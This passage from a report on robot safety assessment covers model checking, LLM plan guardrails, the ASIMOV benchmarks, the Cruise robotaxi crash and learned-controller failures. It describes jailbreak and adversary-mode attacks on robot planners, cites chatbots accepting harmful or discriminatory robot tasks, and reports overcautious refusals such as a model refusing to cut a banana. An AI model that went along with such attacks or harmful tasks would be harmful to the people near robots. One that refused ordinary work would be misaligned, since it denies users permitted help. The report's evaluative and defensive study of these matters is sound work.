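The dressing robot's model makes the less obvious assumption that the phone system will complete a call within 60 seconds of the robot's request. The fall rule also allows 60 seconds, so the program passed partly because the phone in the model always connects in time. In a flat with poor reception, the real robot could run the same program and break the rule.

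One sign that the modelled environment is too favourable is that the verdict changes when the engineers make conditions slightly worse, for example by letting the phone take two minutes. Another is a log from the real robot that contains a sequence of events the model cannot produce. Sensor errors often cause such differences.

The usual remedy is to start with an environment in which anything can happen. This produces false alarms, as Bremner and colleagues found when they tried to prove that their robot always chooses a task. The checker quickly returned a counterexample, because the unrestricted environment could supply inconsistent comparisons of tasks. The first task might be better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, which left the robot with no best option.

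They then assumed that the comparisons were consistent, which removed the false alarm and made the search for three tasks small enough to finish. They warn that such assumptions may be wrong, and give informal proofs of this one based on how objects behave in space. They also describe generating the checker's environment and a monitor for the working robot from the same description, so the monitor can react if an assumption fails.

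Engineers should add assumptions one at a time, each to rule out a counterexample they have good reason to think impossible, and list them next to the verdict. For the dressing robot, the list would include "a support call connects within 60 seconds", which someone can check by timing a call from the user's flat.

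## Checking robots whose behaviour is learned

All of these checks need a behaviour model, and a robot with a learned controller does not come with one. Engineers drew the states and transitions of the ALMI design. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its developers chose its structure and training examples, but nobody wrote down what the robot does when a person falls.

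The network has no part that corresponds to HumanOnFloor or "fetching ingredients", so a rule has nothing to refer to. It also has far too many possible inputs to search. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a slight change in the light produces a new image. Model checking works on the small fall model because the robot keeps returning to the same few situations, but almost every input to the network is new.

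Some robots use separate models for planning and movement, which helps an assessor. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released to partner companies in November 2026, one model plans actions from instructions and video, and another generates the movement commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. If the planner writes its plan as a list of steps, software can check the list before the robot moves.

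Engineers have four substitutes for checking the network itself.

| Substitute | What a pass guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a simple supervisor around the learned controller | No command that breaks the supervisor's rules reaches the motors | Whether the sensors are right, and every danger the rules do not mention |
| Check each plan before the robot carries it out | The listed steps satisfy the formulas | Whether the formulas are right, and how the robot performs each step |
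| Extract a finite model from the robot's behaviour | The extracted model satisfies the rules | Behaviour that the model leaves out |
| Test on a catalogue of situations | The robot, or part of it, gave acceptable answers in those situations | All other situations |

### Supervisors and extracted models

A supervisor is a small conventional program between the learned controller and the motors. For example, it might pass on every command until a person comes closer than the protective separation distance, then stop the robot. Engineers can model the supervisor as a state machine and the learned controller as an environment that may issue any command at any time. If a model checker finds no violation of a rule, the rule holds in the model whatever commands the learned controller issues.

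This is the strongest guarantee of the four, but it covers only what a simple program can detect. A supervisor can compare a distance with a limit, but it cannot recognise that a can of hairspray does not belong on a hot stove. It is also better at blocking actions than at producing them. To enforce the four-minute fall rule, it would have to run the timer and place the call itself, and it would still need a trained detector to identify the fall.

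Engineers can extract a finite model of a robot by running it many times, sorting what they see into a few states, such as "idle" and "carrying", and recording which state follows which. An ordinary model checker can then prove properties of the model, but these may not hold for the robot, because the model is built from a sample of its behaviour. If the robot stopped cooking in all 200 recorded falls, the model will contain no trace in which it kept cooking, although the real robot might do so on the 201st. The states may also be too coarse, for example if "carrying" covers both a cold pan and a pan of boiling water. A proof about the model would apply to the robot's network only if the model provably included everything the network can do, which is very hard to establish for a large network.

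### Checking a plan before the robot carries it out

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a plan checker called RoboGuard. A designer gives it safety rules in ordinary language and a list of the robot's commands, such as "goto" followed by a destination. RoboGuard then works in five steps while the robot is running.

1. It receives the robot's current map, a graph of places and objects that shows which places connect and what the robot can reach from each.
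2. A language model applies each rule to this map and writes a formula in linear temporal logic. This model never sees the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot talk it out of a rule.
3. The software joins the formulas with "and" and turns the result into an automaton, a small state machine that reads a plan one step at a time.
4. It feeds the robot's proposed plan through the automaton.
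5. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies the formulas.

For the care robot, the rule might be "respect the user's privacy", and the map might show that the user is in the bathroom. The language model could then write a formula that forbids goto(bathroom) before ask(user). The automaton needs three states: Unasked, Asked and Broken. It starts in Unasked, and every state except Broken is accepting.

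| Proposed plan | State after each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| goto(hall), ask(user), goto(bathroom) | Unasked, Asked, Asked | The robot carries out the plan |
| goto(hall), goto(bathroom), ask(user) | Unasked, **Broken**, **Broken** | RoboGuard replaces the plan |

The first plan passes even if the user answers "no", because a plan lists the robot's actions but not people's replies. The robot would have to update its map after the answer and recheck the rest of the plan.

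The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with a planner based on GPT-4o. They attacked the planner with jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to get around a model's safety training. Under these attacks, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%, without worsening its performance on safe plans.

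Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed, so the remaining failures probably come from formulas that did not cover a danger. The researchers acknowledge that the proof's value depends on how well the language model interprets the rules. It also depends on how well the model interprets the map, and the formulas cannot protect a person who is missing from the map because the camera did not detect them.

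Two other limits matter for a care robot. Linear temporal logic cannot express a deadline such as "within four minutes". And if the formulas contain only prohibitions, a robot that does nothing satisfies them all, even when someone has fallen and needs help.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a similar system, *Safety Chip*, which also translates safety instructions into temporal logic and checks a language model's plans against them. *SafePlan* (2025) takes a similar approach but adds conditions for each action. Before picking up an object, for instance, the robot must be at the object's location and not already holding it.

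The systems differ in whether a person reads the formulas. In *T3 Planner* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro translates instructions into signal temporal logic, and annotators who know formal methods check their syntax and meaning. RoboGuard writes its formulas while the robot is operating, so nobody has time to read them. An assessor approving such a robot before deployment can approve the designer's rules and a sample of translations, but not the formulas the robot will use.

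### The ASIMOV benchmark

Somebody has to think of each rule a plan checker enforces, and homes contain more dangers than anyone can list. Google DeepMind therefore tested whether models recognise danger without a specific rule for it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model must judge whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation.

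Software generated most of the scenes, because staging real accidents would be dangerous. The process started with ordinary frames from videos of homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make a frame riskier, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the edit. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new image, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. The context matters because a robot may have a good reason to pick up a chainsaw on a demolition job but not while clearing a dinner table.

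A second group of questions came from American hospital records of injuries. Gemini turned cases from 2023 into short scenes, such as a man slicing carrots on a mandoline, and paired them with safe and unsafe actions. A third group covered moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. The researchers also photographed some scenes and chose instructions whose safety depends on what the picture shows, such as "Place finger under this".

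The validation set contains 2,273 instructions, 1,140 of which people labelled by voting on whether each was undesirable. The benchmark's "alignment" score is the share of a model's yes-or-no answers that match these labels, and guessing scores about 50%.

### Robot constitutions

The same paper tests whether written rules improve the answers. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of a model's prompt. Gemini wrote most of the rules based on the invented scenes. The chainsaw image, for example, led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Software then merged thousands of these rules into shorter lists.

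A language model amended the robot's rules by imagining a case in which a rule would give the wrong result and changing the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human, would rule out surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

The researchers ran each test in a normal mode and in an adversary mode, in which they prompted the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. The table shows some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

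| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | **84.3%** |

Most of the difference between the 84.3% reported in the abstract and the 58.6% comes from the adversary mode. In normal use, the best constitution in the table gained about four percentage points over no constitution, and the unamended list of 32 rules did worse than no constitution. The comparison is also slightly imperfect, because the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable when it had no constitution, but whether the instruction broke the rules when it had one. Sermanet and colleagues consider the second question less ambiguous.

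With only "Do no harm" as its constitution, the model scored 86.3% in normal mode, so most of the knowledge was already in the model. Longer constitutions helped mainly when the model had instructions to misbehave, because specific rules leave the model less to interpret. But the best constitution is almost 300,000 characters long. Few people would read it before approving it, and the robot has to process it with every request.

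Constitutions also lack the exact meaning of SLEEC rules. One generated list of 64 rules includes "I should respect the privacy and property of others", and a model checker cannot check that rule for conflicts with the other 63. Sermanet and colleagues accept that conflicts and repetitions remain. They also found a generated rule against touching door handles without adult supervision, which would prevent a care robot from opening doors on its own.

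### Newer tests and current robot models

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, an extension of the ASIMOV benchmark. It has 319 written scenes, 287 generated videos, and 164 images, each with a physical limit that the model must respect. Five people answered the questions about each written scene and video, and the team discarded items on which the five disagreed too much.

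The physical limits draw on standards for industrial robots, including ISO 10218-1:2025 and ISO/TS 15066. In one example, the robot can lift 10 kg with each arm and must use both for anything heavier, up to 20 kg. The model receives a picture and has to point to the objects the robot can safely lift. It fails if any point lands on an object that exceeds the limit.

On average, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenes. On video, Claude's accuracy was 27% lower and GPT-5's was 40% lower. In tests of physical limits, the models broke the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often because they misjudged what the gripper could hold. These models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the latest ones, but the gap between text and video accuracy is a reason to distrust any safety score based on text alone.

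A test inspired by a standard is much weaker than a test of its clauses. ISO 10218 also covers functional safety, which pointing at the right boxes does not test, so a good score on the 164 images is not evidence of conformity with the standard.

Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic alongside Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* describes ASIMOV-Agentic as a test of whether a system detects that a command will lead to harm, but gives no scores.

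ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test that uses unsafe requests disguised as harmless ones, followed in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of these requests, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News, relaying Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%, so the two reports may refer to different measures. All the figures come from Google, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified them.

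Infobae also reports that the new system completed tasks safely 33% more often near obstacles and 43% more often near people. These results are more relevant than answers to questions because they measure what the robot does, but they are hard to interpret without the old system's success rates. Near people, for example, a 43% increase could mean a rise from 60% to about 86%, or from 30% to about 43%.

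### Robots that accepted harmful tasks

Researchers outside the robot companies have reported worse results. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested four chatbots from December 2023. They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and a camera, and gave it 31 harmful tasks mixed with ordinary ones such as making coffee. The chatbot had to rate how feasible each task was and, in one version of the test, say whether it was acceptable.

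| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Failures for rating harmful tasks feasible | Failures for rating impossible tasks feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The "impossible" tasks included sorting people into criminals and non-criminals by appearance. All four chatbots accepted a task that involved taking away people's mobility aids without permission. This failure matters especially for a care robot, because a wheelchair in its way looks to the robot like any other obstacle.

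The wording of an instruction strongly affected whether the models rejected it. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A model would therefore look safer when tested with a catalogue that names harms than with one that describes them as a user might.

The team also tested two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, for discrimination by changing only the description of the person in a prompt. This method is useful because nobody has to decide on the right answer in advance. A model fails if its answer changes for no good reason. GPT-3.5 predicted that a "Gypsy" person's room would be dirty but not a "Romani" person's, although the words refer to the same group. Mistral 7B chose a disgusted facial expression for the robot when it met people described as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

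No robot moved in this study, the chatbots are old, and the main safety test was run only once. The feasibility results are also open to dispute, because a model may correctly rate blackmail as feasible and still refuse to do it. The acceptability ratings are better evidence. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) concludes from the study that a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot in care or industry. It also reports the researchers' call for independent safety certification like that used for aircraft and medicines.

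The company Robocurve tested AI-controlled robots on physical tasks. In one trial, researchers put a baby doll next to a baguette and told the robot to stab the thing that was not bread. According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, robots crossed the accepted risk threshold in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد* adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab the doll but put a can on a lit stove and a utensil in a toaster.

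Both articles rely on British newspapers, and neither gives the number of tests or defines the threshold, so the percentages are hard to interpret. The individual failures are still informative, because the model refused the obvious danger but missed the ones that depend on knowing what heat does to a can.

### How far to trust a test score

The ASIMOV questions test a robot's judgement but not its actions. A planner may correctly call an instruction unsafe, yet the separate network that moves the arm may still knock over a pan while carrying out a safe one. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, points out that a single action can immediately change the risks around a robot, which a fixed list of questions does not capture. Simulated trials help, but they usually restart after each attempt, so they do not show whether a robot can recover from its own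 mistake.

A model that judges whether instructions are acceptable also makes mistakes. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, the model refused to let somebody cut a banana because it counted as a fragile object. When harmful requests are rare, wrong refusals can outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 instructions are harmful and the model is right 88% of the time about both kinds. It will stop 88 harmful instructions and miss 12, but will also refuse 1,188 harmless ones. Only about 7% of its refusals will be correct, and annoyed users will look for a way to switch it off. The real figure should be better, because ASIMOV's scenes are harder than most kitchen requests, but every evaluation that reports a score for harmful requests should also report how often the model refuses harmless ones.

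The same researchers tested whether a second model could check commands from a planner that an attacker had taken over. Several versions caught every bad command. But the test had only seven driving situations, and every command was bad, so a model that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

If published test questions end up in a model's training data, the model may remember answers instead of recognising dangers. Training on similar questions causes a milder version of this problem. Jindal and colleagues trained a robot model on 200 new examples made by the same method as their test, and it then broke fewer physical limits than any of the major models. It may have learned to respect limits in general, or only to handle pictures of this type. An assessor can find out by testing it on scenes kept private, preferably photographs from the building where the robot will work.

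An average score can hide severe failures, as it can with questionnaires. If ASIMOV-Jailbreak has 1,500 prompts, as UA.News reports, resistance of 98.8% to 99.5% means that about 8 to 18 prompts got through. Whether those led to a spilled drink or a stabbing matters far more than a half-point difference in the score. Azeem and colleagues instead call a system unsafe after one dangerous failure. One such failure is a sensible reason to stop and investigate, although almost every model will fail if given enough prompts. They add that even a model with no failures is not necessarily safe. A more useful report than a percentage or a bare "unsafe" would list every severe failure separately and treat each as a reason to withhold approval until somebody has explained it.

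The developers of these tests do not claim that a good score is enough. Sermanet and colleagues state that their constitutions are for research and not for deployments that need safety guarantees. They propose a physically separate "safety brain" to check every command, but had not built it. They favour written constitutions because people can read and change them, unlike the values implicit in a network. Jindal and colleagues argue that the alternative to invented scenes is to wait for reports of real accidents, which would mean great harm to people. This is a good reason to run the tests, but it does not make a pass stronger evidence of safety.

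Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* presents safety as semantic, physical and operational layers, each of which can stop a hazard from becoming an accident. The model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) published in July, forbids using the model in safety-critical work, including healthcare and anything where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Using it in a robot that decides whether to call for help after a fall would be hard to reconcile with those terms.

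Using several layers of protection is the best answer to the critics, provided that the layers fail for different reasons. If the planner, the judge and the person detector all use the same camera, a greasy lens can make all three fail at once. The assessor should therefore test the layers together under the same fault. At least one layer, such as a protective stop triggered by a laser scanner, should work without the camera or the language model. That layer should also run on the robot itself, because Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers and a person can move before a command arrives.

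## Why a robot can pass the check and still cause harm

Suppose the ALMI engineers fix the late emergency call, and the model checker then finds no trace that breaks the fall rule. The care robot could still leave a user on the floor without help if its sensors miss the fall, the user's flat differs from the model, or the rules don't cover what went wrong. Each of these problems needs a different fix, so an assessor has to tell them apart.

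### True rules and false readings

The check assumes that HumanOnFloor and humanAssents are always correct, but on the real robot they depend on a trained detector and on speech recognition, which both make mistakes.

Suppose the detector catches 95% of falls and the robot hears the user's agreement correctly 97% of the time. The table shows what would happen in 200 falls after which the user would agree to a call.

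| Stage | Calculation | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| The user falls and would agree to a call | given | 200 |
| The robot detects the fall | 200 × 0.95 | 190 |
| It also hears her agreement correctly | 190 × 0.97 | about 184 |
| She does not get the required call | 200 − 184 | **about 16** |

Only about 92% of these falls lead to the required call, even though the model complies in every trace. The detector causes ten of the failures and speech recognition causes about six.

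The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and therefore that the robot hears as well after a fall as at any other time. But a user lying face down behind a table may be hard to understand. If the robot heard only 85% of users correctly after a fall, almost 40 of the 200 would get no call.

None of these failures would look like a violation in the robot's own log. If the detector misses the fall, HumanOnFloor never occurs and the rule never applies. If the robot mishears the user, the log shows that the user refused and the robot respected the refusal. Software that compared the log with the rule would pass all 200 cases, so an assessor needs an independent record of falls, such as a carer's notes.

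A detector's output can also change from one moment to the next. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes software that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a person, it rates the object as 26% likely to be a human and 67% likely to be a road sign. The ALMI model treats a fall as a single event, but on the robot somebody has to choose how many frames, at what level of confidence, count as a fall. A strict setting misses more falls, while a loose one makes the robot ask about a fall whenever the user reaches under the sink.

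A robot can pass the check and still cause harm when the check relies on a measure that has no reported error rate, or one whose error rate comes from different conditions. For example, a fall detector's score on healthy volunteers falling onto mats in a bright studio is weak evidence of how well it will detect an elderly person's fall in a dark kitchen.

### A rule followed on a wrong belief

A wrong belief can also make a robot follow a safety rule at a moment when doing so causes harm. This happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 with a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigations that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

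A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane beside the robotaxi, and the impact sent her into the robotaxi's path.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 m ahead of it |
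| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h |

She survived with severe injuries. According to Cruise, the software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

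Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman concludes that designers also have to consider "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as designed but the design is not good enough. The standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of risk in road vehicles. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) attributes such risks to the complexity of automated driving in an open environment, which leaves uncertainty in the safety assessment.

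A model checker could have passed this design. The car's behaviour would have satisfied the rule "after a side impact, leave the traffic lane". It would also have satisfied "never move when you believe that a person is under the car", because the software held no such belief, even though a side camera had the pedestrian's lower legs in view throughout. The car finally stopped because her body made a wheel slip, and the software treated the slip as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

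The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this vehicle-industry term means only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The risk does not have to be minimal, so a car can satisfy a rule requiring this condition while making the situation worse.

Cruise and Koopman disagree about whether the first impact was avoidable. Cruise stated that the car "unavoidably struck her", but Koopman cites Exponent's finding that the car would have missed her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Rough arithmetic makes the finding plausible. Stopping from that speed within 6.6 m takes a deceleration of about 5 m/s², plus a little more to allow for brake delay, which a car can manage on a dry road.

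Cruise paid for both investigations, which is an obvious weakness. Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, according to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Smith, 2024). Parts of Exponent's published report are also heavily redacted. But Cruise had no reason to invent facts that made its car look worse, so the finding about braking deserves some trust.

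An assessor can look for any step in a behaviour model that takes the robot from "stopped" to "moving" soon after a collision or other unusual event. If the only condition for that step is that the sensors detect nothing, a sensor error is enough to cause harm. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then.

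Waiting can cause problems too. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked the streets, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the design. Designers of a care robot could face a similar choice. If the robot bumps into something it cannot identify, a rule for faults might send it back to its charging station to keep the kitchen floor clear. It would be safer to stay still until somebody confirms that the user is not lying against its wheels.

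### People and physics that the model leaves out

The same crash shows what can happen when a model of human behaviour is too simple. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the robotaxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. She left the lane in time, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take care and reduce speed, or take other necessary action. Afterwards, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical".

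The word "unrealistic" is a useful sign that a team may have excluded a situation from its model without estimating how likely it is. A team has to exclude some situations, but it should write down how often it expects each one and what would happen if it occurred.

Models also leave out physics. Farrell and colleagues include a case study of an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. It has to cope with ocean currents, has no GPS, and gets information from sonar at a limited rate. If its behaviour model gave it the pipe's exact position at every step, the vehicle could follow the pipe in every trace but lose it in a strong current at sea.

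### Learned controllers that fail when the scene changes

Robots with learned controllers may depend on details of a scene that nobody thought important. Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many models complete more than 90% of these tasks, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see. A model can therefore score well by memorising its training tasks.

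*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one aspect of the scenes at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of these models.

| Model | Original scenes | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | **6.6%** | 79.6% | 70.4% |
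| UniVLA | 95.2% | **4.3%** | 50.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% |

The models had apparently learned where things usually are. Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene, and the arm still tried to grasp it in its usual place. The arm also made almost the same movements when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success rate on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the model usually reached for the original one.

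These results suggest how a robot could injure someone. If an arm reaches for the place where the pan usually stands, it may close its gripper on the user's hand. The failures happened in a simulator, where nobody can be hurt, so the results do not measure how often a robot would injure someone.

Approving a plan means assuming that the robot can carry out its steps in sequence, and that assumption can be wrong. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a robot arm could put a bowl on a stove and could turn on a stove, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

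Newer models have the same problem in a milder form. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The disturbances lowered the models' success rates from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most on average, followed by errors in the arm's reading of its own position. Delayed commands cut success by roughly half.

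Success rates in normal runs were a poor guide to which model was more robust. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of normal runs, but GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57% of disturbed runs and AVA-VLA in 50%. Results under mild disturbances did not reliably predict results under strong ones either. OpenVLA-OFT kept about 60% of its normal success rate with slight motion blur, but only 2% with strong blur.

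OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA failed almost every time when the instruction contained distracting text, even at the mildest setting. This is surprising if instructions have little effect on OpenVLA-OFT's actions. Perhaps unfamiliar text disrupts the model even though the text's meaning does not guide its actions.

On the tests by Fei and colleagues, the best overall scores have risen, but scores still vary widely with what is changed. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 87.8% of cases overall, but in only 60.9% when the camera moves and 58.4% when the objects do. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scores 96.75% on the standard tasks and about 80% on the altered ones, but 60.77% when the arm starts in a different pose. A third model, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), reaches 69.7% overall but just 9.8% when the camera moves. Most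 of these tests change one thing at a time, but in a real kitchen somebody may knock the camera, switch on a lamp and move the pan on the same evening.

An assessor should be suspicious of a single average success rate, especially if the test scenes resemble the training scenes. A quick way to test for memorised movements is to remove the object the robot is supposed to pick up and see whether the arm still reaches for it.

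### Hazards missing from the catalogue

A catalogue written for wheeled robots can omit the main hazard of a robot with legs. The safe-distance formula lets a person stand right next to a robot that is not moving, which makes sense for the wheeled TIAGo. But a two-legged robot 1.8 m tall that has obeyed the formula can still lose power and fall on anyone within about 1.8 m.

A speed limit does not help much if the robot falls. An 80 kg robot walking at 1 m/s has a kinetic energy of 40 joules. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by 0.7 m releases about 550 joules, almost 14 times as much.

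Robots of this weight already exist. The 4NE1, a humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics, weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The company's founder says it tries to recover its balance if a joint fails, and collapses onto itself if it cannot. This may be a good design, but there is no finished standard for testing it, and the one being written is not due until 2028.

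The same report mentions two incidents that spread online in 2026. One humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. The report gives no cause for either, so they might have been failures of sensing, control or supervision. Manufacturers said they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. That is only mildly reassuring, because few of these robots work close to people. At one car-parts factory, for example, Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage.

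Humanoid robots may leave their safety cages before the safety standard is ready. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects this by about April 2028. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology is advancing.

An assessor can find missing hazards by comparing the catalogue with incident reports for similar robots. Every hazard in those reports should have an entry. If no standard covers a hazard, its entry should describe the manufacturer's own test.

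### Rules that a robot keeps in letter but not in purpose

A rule can also cover the right hazard and still permit the behaviour it was meant to prevent. The repaired fall rule bans the robot from calling for help for one minute if a responsive user refuses. If a user falls and clearly says she does not want anyone to come, and the robot calls for help 61 seconds later, the model still passes the check. This is not a vacuous pass, because the rule applied and the robot obeyed it.

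A manufacturer might even choose this behaviour, because an unwanted call causes an awkward visit, while a missed emergency could lead to a lawsuit. The robot would then ignore every refusal after a minute, and the company could truthfully say that it complied with the rule on autonomy.

A permanent ban would be no better, since the user may be confused or her condition may get worse. The team could instead require the robot to ask again after a minute, and to call only if she agrees or no longer responds.

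An assessor can find such loopholes by looking for the worst behaviour that would still pass. For example, if the engineers use the model checker to try to prove that the robot never calls after a refusal, it will return a trace in which the robot does call. The people who wrote the rule can then decide whether they meant to allow this.

### Documents written to pass

Sometimes an organisation has the information it needs but produces its documents mainly to get approval. The best-known criticism of this is Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review of 2009, the official report on a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The Nimrod Review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because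 the type had flown for some 30 years, and that they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise and missed the chance to find serious design flaws.

A robot can pass a compliance check because the team weakened the check instead of fixing the robot. When a model of the robot fails, the team can change the robot, but it is usually easier to relax the rule or add a favourable assumption about the environment. Either of these changes to the check may be justified, as when experts revised a firefighting drone's battery rule. An assessor should be suspicious if the team has responded to every failed check by relaxing a rule rather than changing the robot.

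Cruise's conduct after the crash is a recent example from robotics, although it concerns accident reports rather than a safety case. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Koopman writes that the company left this out of both its one-day and ten-day reports to the federal road safety regulator. A paralegal had drafted the reports, and two senior employees had approved a draft narrative that omitted the dragging.

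Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Managers had planned to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably interfered with the video in three of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

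The company also had a written plan for responding to accidents, but staff did not follow it because they found it "too manually intensive". An assessor who only checked whether the plan existed would have marked the requirement as met. A better check would have been to ask when staff had last practised the plan.

### Gaps in meaning, responsibility and liability

When a compliant robot hurts somebody, it can be hard to say who should be held responsible. Burton and colleagues describe three gaps that contribute to this problem. The right-hand column applies them to the care robot.

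| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic gap | A specification that captures everything people intend | "Respect her wishes but keep her safe" becomes a one-minute ban |
| Responsibility gap | A person who had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame | Nobody could have predicted why the detector missed this fall |
| Liability gap | Somebody who must compensate the victim | The user pays for her own treatment |

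They trace all three to the same causes: the surroundings are unpredictable, the system is complex, and people have handed decisions over to it.

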